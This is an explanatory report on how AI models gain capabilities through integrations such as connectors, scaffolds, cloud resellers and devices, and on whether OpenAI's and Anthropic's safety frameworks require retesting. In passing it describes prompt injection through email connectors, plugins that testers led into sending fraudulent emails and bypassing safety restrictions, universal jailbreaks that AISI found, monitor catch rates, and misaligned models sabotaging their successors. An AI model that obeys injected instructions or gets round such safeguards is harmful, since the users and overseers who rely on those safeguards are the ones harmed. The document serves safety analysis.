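# How AI capabilities reach users through integrations, and whether safety review keeps pace

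## What does it mean to release a capability through an integration?

An integration is any connection that puts an AI model to use inside other software, data or equipment. Examples include a study app that answers pupils' questions with a language model, a mail assistant, a bank's document search and a talking household speaker. The developer, the company that trains the model, normally announces it once and publishes test results at the same time. Products that use the model often come later, and many are built by other companies. A capability reaches people through an integration when they can do something with the model only because somebody has connected it to a tool, data or an audience that it lacked at launch.

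### The model and the system around it

People use the word "model" for two things, which makes it hard to say what a safety test covered. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, then proposed a way to distinguish models from systems. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, or weights) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that ties the parts together. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation, therefore belongs to the system, as does a database that the product searches for relevant passages. A fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained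 and attached to the original ones, belongs to the model.

The EU AI Act makes much the same distinction. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT as a model working with a content filter, so by this standard it was a system from the start. According to the European Commission, AI agents, which carry out tasks through tools with limited human involvement, typically count as systems too because they have an interface.

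A criminal case in China depended on the distinction between a model and the product built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two people who built AlienChat, a subscription chatbot running on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the model was inherently able to produce sexual content. The court examined how they had modified the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the conversations. The product behaved differently even though, as Sun and colleagues point out, nobody had altered the model.

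Developers' documents have changed along with their products. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. In a system card, a developer reports the tests and safeguards for a release. Much of the content comes from pre-deployment testing, the evaluations and adversarial tests run before a model or feature becomes available. How much these tests find depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Part of that effort usually goes into a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and a plan to follow. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger.

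### From GPT-2 to the cloud catalogue

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 became the standard example of staged release, in which a developer gives access in steps, by users, features or model versions, so that it can fix problems found at one step before taking the next. OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model without describing a "staged release", a term it began to use only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported that summer.

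The pauses produced evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the model sizes and got average scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI gave the small last increase as a reason for releasing the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI could not take back weights that people had already downloaded, and it only partly controlled the timing of access, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model themselves.

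When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. OpenAI (2020) explained that this let it respond to misuse after release, which it could not do with an open-source model. At first, only approved customers could join the private beta, and every application had to pass a production review before going live. Reviewers assessed each product separately as a system, asking who its end users were, how open-ended it was and what the applicant planned to do about misuse.

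OpenAI's pre-launch review of products lasted less than three years. The company removed it in March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to API customers. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the change to better automated monitoring. So the main control moved from before a product's launch to after it. The same announcement presented several partners (a partner is a company or public body that builds or runs a product on a developer's model), including Snap, whose chat app had 750 million monthly users, and the study platform Quizlet. Partners could also gain access through a license. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

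Plugins, an early form of connector, also arrived in March 2023. A connector is a plugin, app or tool server that lets a model read data or act in another service. A language model on its own can only produce text, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) compares the new tools to "eyes and ears". Before release, testers found ways for unprotected plugins to send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI responded by starting with a small group of users and limiting its own tools. The web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter had no internet connection. OpenAI had less control over plugins from companies such as Expedia and Slack. It could decide who offered them and who could turn them on, but it didn't own the services they connected to.

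A cloud reseller sells access to another company's model on its own cloud platform. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced its catalogue, Bedrock, in April 2023. *Amazon Bedrock Is Now Generally Available* (AWS, 2023) lists models from Anthropic, Cohere and others beside Amazon's own. By October 2026 Bedrock held more than a hundred models, an AWS executive said in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026). That month OpenAI also agreed to sell its models through Google, a direct competitor, according to *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026). The developer still chooses which models to list, but the reseller takes over most of the day-to-day control over customers. OpenAI presents Google Cloud's access controls and data governance as an attraction of the deal.

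Developers can restrict access through any of these routes with a limited preview, which is a release to selected organisations before general availability or instead of it. It is debatable whether this makes a release safer.

### Available, accessible, connected

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the usual framework for these choices, arranges releases from 2018 to 2022 along six levels of access.

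| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Everything | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | Timing, and research between stages | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Accounts, inputs and outputs | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from programs, sometimes fine-tuning | Usage tracking, rate limits, cutting off access | GPT-3 |
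| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Little, since users can disable filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Very little | BLOOM |

The second level fits a little awkwardly with the others because it describes a schedule, while they each describe a form of access. Solaiman placed each model by its original release and notes that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today. A model can also move along the scale by accident, as when the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company began offering hosted access.

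*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that the debate about release had focused too much on whether a model is available and too little on whether it is accessible. A model is available if the developer has released it, and accessible to a given person if they can use it. Accessibility depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, APIs and the skill required) and utility (for instance, whether the model works in the person's language). For example, anyone who accepted the licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could have the weights, but running them locally took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. A free chat page removes that obstacle for everyone, including people with harmful purposes.

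Still, neither scheme shows which tools a model has or whose data it reads. One API customer might build a flashcard app, and another an agent that reads a company's mail and pays its invoices. Both products sit at the same level of the gradient and may be equally cheap and easy to use, but the flashcard app can give a pupil a wrong answer, whereas the agent can send money to a fraudster. The 2025 scheme partly addresses this by including interfaces and restrictions on users' age and region among its variables, but these describe only how people reach the model.

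According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the 2023 gradient and two related proposals all concern decisions that a developer makes about its own interface. They leave out the connections that partners or users make later. That is a large omission, because nearly all of the 30 widely used agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) run on just three families of models.

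Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, has a checklist that covers connections. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has developers first choose a release type and then decide separately whether they are launching a significant update. It gives linking a model to live databases as an example of such an update, and recommends going through the governance steps again.

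### One model, five routes

Suppose a developer launches a language model, Alder, in March. For several weeks before the launch, the developer's staff and a few outside testers prompted the model through an internal API. They also gave it a scaffold with a web browser and a sandbox for running code. The developer reports the results in the system card.

The first product is the developer's own chat app. It adds a system prompt, file uploads, a memory of past conversations, and filters on inputs and outputs. Anyone with an account can use it. The developer holds the logs and owns every part, so it could have tested this product before launch and let outsiders test it too. But if all testing went through the internal API, nobody tested the memory feature.

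In May a company that sells homework help connects its app to Alder through the API. The model's weights are the same, but the system prompt is new, the model can search pupils' past work, and many of the users are thirteen. The filters in the developer's chat app don't cover the homework app unless the developer also applies them to API traffic. The developer keeps logs of the requests for as long as its retention terms allow, but only the company knows who made them and what appeared on the screen. Only the company can test the whole product, which is why Partnership on AI says such firms are crucial to foreseeing the risks of a particular deployment. The company's test results may also go out of date. In 2023 the standard API name for OpenAI's chat model always led to the current recommended version unless the customer asked for a dated one, so the model in a partner's product could change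 without the partner changing anything.

A user of the chat app switches on a mail connector written by a small software firm. Alder can now read her inbox and send messages in her name. It also takes in text from strangers, who can hide instructions in an email, an attack known as prompt injection. A filter built to catch harmful answers may not flag a polite message to the wrong recipient. The developer logs the model's call to the connector, and the firm or the mail service logs what was sent. Both the developer and the firm could have tested Alder with the connector, and whoever runs the connector directory might have reviewed it. Combinations of connectors are harder to check. OpenAI named 12 outside companies behind its first plugins, which makes 66 possible pairs, and the results can also depend on what is in a user's mailbox.

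A bank buys Alder from the cloud reseller that already stores its customer records, and never deals with the developer. The reseller supplies the access controls, perhaps its own filters, and a service for building agents. Amazon has such a service for OpenAI's models in public preview, which OpenAI (2026) describes as helping agents maintain context across longer tasks. Bank staff use Alder, and the reseller or the bank holds the logs. The contract determines whether the developer sees any of them. Before the reseller listed Alder, the developer could have tested it on the reseller's platform, and the reseller could have tested its agent service with Alder inside, but neither could have tested with the bank's records.

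By the autumn a manufacturer has put Alder into a home speaker with a camera and control of the front-door lock. Children and visitors talk to it without having an account or accepting any terms. The manufacturer chooses the filters. To make the speaker work offline, it also compresses the model to fit a small chip, which changes the model itself. Compression can reduce performance, as Solaiman and colleagues note, and tests on the full-size version do not show what the compressed one will refuse to do. The logs may stay on the device, where neither company sees them. Testing requires the hardware, so the manufacturer has to do it, or the developer can if the manufacturer lends it a prototype.

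The developer could not have tested the speaker in March because it did not exist yet. The homework app did not exist either, but the developer could have written a mock tutoring prompt. It could also have set up a dummy mailbox full of hostile emails. A reviewer can make the same inventory for a real model by listing the tools, data, users, filters and logs that changed on each route after launch, then checking which of those changes the launch tests covered.

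## How can an integration add capabilities that the launch tests did not see?

The homework app, the mail assistant and the bank's search tool all used the same Alder weights, but they could do different things. An integration can change a model's capability (whether it can do a task at all), its reliability (how often it succeeds) or its exposure (how many people and systems its mistakes and misuse can reach). Launch tests can measure capability and reliability, but only with the tools, prompts and time that the testers supplied.

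### Tools, memory and permission to act

A tool can give a model a capability it did not have. A browser lets it read papers published after its training ended, and a way to run code lets it compute a long calculation instead of working through it in words. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. A tool has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. A web browser gave a gain of more than 13 on one question-answering test. Retrieving similar text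 from a database gave a gain of more than 43 on one text-prediction test, though less on others.

These figures are now out of date. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their point that such improvements cost little compared with training a model has held up better. Fine-tuning a model for one of these improvements typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and better prompting took none. Far more companies could afford to build on GPT-4 than could pay for its training run, which took an estimated $50 million in compute.

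Partners can also fine-tune a model to give it specialist knowledge or a house style. Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, even when nobody intends it to.

Giving a model permission to act mostly doesn't change what it is capable of. A model that can draft a payment order can do so whether or not the bank's software will carry it out. But once the software does carry it out, a wrong account number that a clerk would have spotted in the draft results in a lost payment.

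Memory lets a user spread a task over days without explaining it again, and the model work on material too long to fit in one conversation. It also creates a store of personal information that the model may reveal by mistake. If testers start every conversation without saved memory, they will see none of these effects.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to pay an invoice and gets each step right 90% of the time. If one error ruins the task, its chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An integration that raises the reliability of each step to 98%, perhaps with a better search tool or clearer error messages, would raise the agent's success rate from about 35% to about 82%.

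*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general formula. A model with per-step accuracy p can complete a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At a 50% success rate, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 98% lengthens the task a model can complete from about 7 steps to about 34.

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, then naming words one at a time and asking for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half its runs without error by the fifteenth turn. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, later answers got worse.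 Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The second assumption can make the formula underestimate the chance of success, because an agent that can run its own checks may catch and repair an earlier mistake.

Repeated attempts make success more likely. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. For example, a model that lacks a fact it needs will lack it on every attempt.

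A model's average test score does not show how much it would gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of a hundred tasks. If it has a one-in-five chance on every task, ten attempts will solve about 89 of them. If it always solves the same 20 tasks and none of the others, ten attempts will still solve 20. Real tests fall somewhere between. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a small share of very hard tasks can make the average climb much more slowly over repeated attempts than the success rate on any one task. Repeated attempts also help only if a person or program can recognise the successful one. Software tests do this for code, and an intruder knows when a password has worked, but a patient given ten conflicting medical answers is no better off without a way to tell which is right.

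A large audience can also expose rare failures that testers are unlikely to see. Suppose Alder gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but an app with ten million conversations a day will produce about a hundred such answers. This calculation again assumes, for simplicity, that conversations are independent. In practice, users copy one another, so a trick that one person finds can soon stop being rare.

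### The same model in a different scaffold

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, runs models under more than one scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists Anthropic's model at 33% with a general-purpose scaffold and 42% with CORE-Agent, the organisers' own scaffold for the benchmark. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists the same model at 78% in Anthropic's coding product, nearly twice its CORE-Agent score, at about half the cost. The product did not improve every model equally, since the older Opus 4.1 reached only 42% in it. *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that the organisers declared the benchmark solved after correcting some grading errors by hand.

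METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, got a very different result. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial products with METR's own simpler scaffolds, including ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which is about chance level. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result. The comparison may be a little unfair to the products, which were designed for a person who checks in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

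Other coding studies fall between these two. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds and again found that the scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three. Cost matters for safety too, because if a scaffold halves the price of an attempt, a customer can make twice as many attempts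 on the same budget.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Princeton leaderboard's results for 18 models and found that, after allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. But on GAIA, a test for general assistants, one change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others, so a developer can't measure a scaffold's benefit once and add it to every later model's score.

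Newer models may depend less on their scaffolds. In coding results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, scores near the top of a test have less room to vary, and the CORE-Bench result shows that a recent model can still gain a lot from its scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, describes the model's performance as robust across several scaffolds and credits training on many sets of tools and formats. If other developers train the same way, partners' scaffolds should produce fewer surprises.

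### The same model with a bigger budget

A product can also let a model work for longer than its testers did. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They used the same simple scaffold for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and raised the token budget well above the usual level. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

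| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
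| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages include models with very different gains, and the mathematics set had only 12 tasks. The gain on software tasks was small because testers already give models generous budgets for them. On HealthBench, extra tokens didn't help much, although repeated submissions did. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't told.

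Models do much better on hacking tests when they can use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, they have the same success rate on tasks that take 14 hours. No model finished a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier study of such attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the user. An API customer could do the same by paying for more tokens.

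Since November 2025, according to AISI, the newest models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones in hacking tests. Older models gained little from budgets that large because they lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes. A budget that was large enough to test last year's model may therefore be too small now. However, a larger budget doesn't help with every kind of security work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), it raised scores on a set of attack exercises but did not meaningfully improve them on a set of defensive investigations, where agents often used it for further searches after they had already missed the key evidence.

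### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined two previously separate products: deep research, which did research on the web, and Operator, which could click and type on websites through a remote browser. ChatGPT agent could also run code in a terminal and connect to services such as Google Drive. It also used a new model related to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, so this case does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the model.

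Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that OpenAI treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserves this level for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It explained that its earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across even if each one looked minor.

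Most of OpenAI's tests showed little change. The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and about as well as o3 on hacking exercises, with 12 attempts at each task. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, also judged the agent similar to past models on the company's tests.

The clearest sign of added capability came from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals through ChatGPT itself. The agent matched o3 on tasks that required little searching and beat it on tasks that involved gathering and analysing many sources. On ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model. Still, the agent improved on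 the tasks where its new tools should have helped. SecureBio also found that the product changed partway through the test. The agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and code and began answering after one short burst of reasoning, and it scored below o3 on the affected questions.

Because of the High classification, OpenAI added safeguards. It trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed practical instructions for research that could be used for peaceful or harmful ends. Software checked all of the agent's traffic, including tool calls, for biology and passed anything relevant to a second model, which decided whether the user could see it. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of what it should have flagged. OpenAI could ban users after automated and human review, and it offered rewards for reports of ways around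 the safeguards. Before launch, AISI found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of request, and OpenAI patched all seven.

OpenAI also limited what the agent could do with its tools. The terminal could download only certain kinds of material. On sensitive sites such as banks and email, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. It asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of the relevant actions in OpenAI's test. OpenAI considered the 91% figure an underestimate. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, in case a prompt injection extracted what it remembered. The company said it might revisit that decision, but an agent with memory would be a different product from the one it tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* soon applied the High classification to the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking too.

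### A lower bound, and when it is enough

OpenAI's framework calls any one round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in use. If a model completes a task, it has the capability, but if it fails, the testers have learned only that it failed with their scaffold and budget. The agent's system card lists longer runs, further fine-tuning and other scaffolds among the things that might have brought out more capability. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% without any retraining.

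AISI caps its standard hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, although it knows this understates what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they can handle or compare them with earlier models. A published score can also be too high, for example if an agent with a browser finds the test answers online. OpenAI left browsing out of some comparisons for this reason. The lower-bound argument therefore applies only when a model has really shown a capability, which a high score alone doesn't guarantee.

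A developer can respond by running more demanding tests before launch. In its framework, OpenAI promises to test with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If the testers' agent is at least as good as anything a partner will build, the partner's product should reveal no new capability. METR's comparison supports this for software work, where simple scaffolds did as well as products that large companies had tuned for their own models. Alder's March tests with a browser and a code sandbox probably cover a coding assistant that a partner launches in May with much the same tools.

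Launch tests can also miss capabilities if their token budget is too small. Ideally, testers would raise the budget until the score stopped improving, but on AISI's shorter hacking tasks all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The best scaffold available in March may also be surpassed by autumn. Success with a browser and a terminal is weak evidence about how a model will perform when connected to laboratory equipment, because the tools and the ways of failing are different.

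Even with the best scaffold, tests show only what a model can do. The March tests might prove that Alder can unlock a door, but they would not show how often the home speaker will unlock one for a stranger who asks.

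## Which changes do developers' own policies say must be retested?

When a developer adds a mail connector to a model after launch, it has to decide whether the launch tests still count. Developers set the rules for that decision in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's rules are based on the deployment, so a change to a product can require retesting an existing model. Anthropic ties its risk reporting to a schedule and to model releases. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

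Both companies limit these policies to extreme harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. A home speaker that unlocks the front door for a burglar would do far less harm than either policy covers. Both companies handle lesser harms under other rules, such as Anthropic's Usage Policy, so a product outside these frameworks may still get some testing.

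### OpenAI: a significant change in deployment

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks (Section 3.2). A Safeguards Report is an internal document that describes the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. The framework also relies on an internal Capabilities Report, which sets out the test results.

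OpenAI's framework gives four examples of what it covers: a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, a minor update whose capabilities have risen unexpectedly, and a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions. Most integrations could qualify only as the last of these, which includes enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding "significant new features". Such a change is covered if it makes the model's existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable".

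Suppose OpenAI had developed Alder, and the model had scored below High for hacking in its March tests. High is the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release. Before adding the mail connector, OpenAI would have to consider whether access to people's mail gave Alder a plausible chance of reaching High. If it saw none, the framework would require no test. If Alder had already been High in March, the connector could not newly raise it to that level, and the main issue would be whether the March safeguards still worked. For example, a filter that reads only what users type would miss an instruction in an email.

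The case for new work is clearest where a safeguard depends on the model lacking a tool. Appendix C lists such safeguards for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI can limit the model's internet access, login credentials and ability to store information. If the Safeguards Report relies on Alder having no way to contact the outside world, a connector that sends email removes that protection, and the report no longer applies.

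OpenAI also defines some of its highest thresholds, which it calls Critical, by what a model could do with tools. One way a model can be Critical in biology is if somebody could connect it to equipment and have it produce a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model can therefore reach the threshold before anyone has connected it to equipment, so launch tests ought to check for this ability. But testers can only try the equipment they have, and a partner with an automated laboratory might discover something they missed.

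OpenAI must test any deployment covered by section 3.2. It runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The framework requires none of this for changes outside section 3.2, so whether a change must be tested depends largely on how OpenAI interprets the word "significant". For example, OpenAI switched off memory for ChatGPT agent. Switching it on would add a feature that OpenAI itself considered risky, but it is unclear from the text whether that change would be significant enough to require testing.

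### Doubtful cases, small updates and reused safeguards

The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reject its recommendations and can act without it. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework does not explain how an unclear case reaches the group. A product team that sees nothing significant in its new connector has no reason to refer it to the group, although any employee can report a suspected violation.

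A footnote covers models that OpenAI derives from other models by distilling them (training a smaller model to imitate the original), fine-tuning them, or quantizing them (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). If the original was below High, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. This presumption is reasonable for a compressed model, which will usually be a little weaker than the original, but less so for a fine-tuned one, since fine-tuning is often meant to make a model better at something. The footnote also applies only to OpenAI's own work, so it would not cover the manufacturer that compressed Alder to fit a speaker.

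The rule for minor updates is partly circular. An update comes under the framework if capabilities have risen unexpectedly, but someone has to measure them to know that. Ordinary product benchmarks would probably reveal a jump in coding ability, but they might well miss one in knowledge of pathogens. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether it measures the rise from the previous update or from the last full report. If it measures from the previous update, a model may improve a lot over ten small updates without any one of them looking remarkable.

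OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little stress-testing beyond what earlier deployments have had (Section 4.2). Version 2 also makes it easier to reuse safeguards. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. It now assesses each safeguard separately, so evidence about one filter can serve for several launches. That works well when the filter handles the same kind of traffic each time. If the homework company's requests pass through the same biology filter as the chat app's, OpenAI has little reason to test the filter from scratch. A connector that brings in strangers' emails changes the traffic, so the old evidence counts for less.

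On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The measures Axios lists concern model development: stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and more research into how the systems reason. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity, and it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

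### Anthropic: a report every three to six months

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Section 3.1 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication.

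The public could therefore wait about seven months for a report that covers a product change. If Anthropic opens a new connector the day after a coverage date, the report for that date may come out 30 days later without mentioning the connector, and the next report may follow six months after that. The wait would be shorter if Anthropic chose to include more recent information.

Anthropic publishes an analysis between reports in two situations, both concerning models. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when a model used inside the company brings a similar jump in risk, in which case Anthropic allows itself 30 days. Under Sun and colleagues' distinction between a model and the system around it, a connector is part of the system, so adding one to an existing Claude model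 would not count as releasing a new model, however much more the product could do.

The regular reports cover older models. For each model, Anthropic has to give the test results and the safeguards in force on the coverage date. But no clause requires it to repeat a test because the products have changed since the test was run. A report in October could cite results from March and still comply if Anthropic considered them good enough evidence.

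Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also suggests why integrations get little attention in this policy. It argues that misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use within Anthropic. That may be right, since a model that helps to train its successors has unusual opportunities for sabotage. But the argument has little bearing on misuse by people, which is the bigger worry when a partner gives a model new tools.

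Section 3.2 covers changes to safeguards. Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with what a Risk Report describes or to report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next Risk Report. This allows it to change a safeguard before explaining the change. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

This self-imposed reporting rule led Anthropic to disclose a serious lapse in August. Its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic also downgraded the verdict of its February report. The disclosure came too late for outsiders to object while the filters were off.

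### What Anthropic's earlier policy required

Until February 2026, Anthropic had rules about when to test its models. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through it. A fourfold rise in Effective Compute was enough. This measure expresses an improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced it, much like the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues calculated for tools. Anthropic measured the rise from the last model it had comprehensively tested, so two updates that each doubled Effective Compute would together have triggered a test.

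Anthropic would also test again when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, including better prompting and agent scaffolds. It used calendar time because it had no good way to measure these improvements. The rule applied to existing models too, so a model whose weights had not changed could need retesting because the software around it had improved. Of the triggers in either company's policies, this one came closest to covering integrations that the developer had neither built nor heard of.

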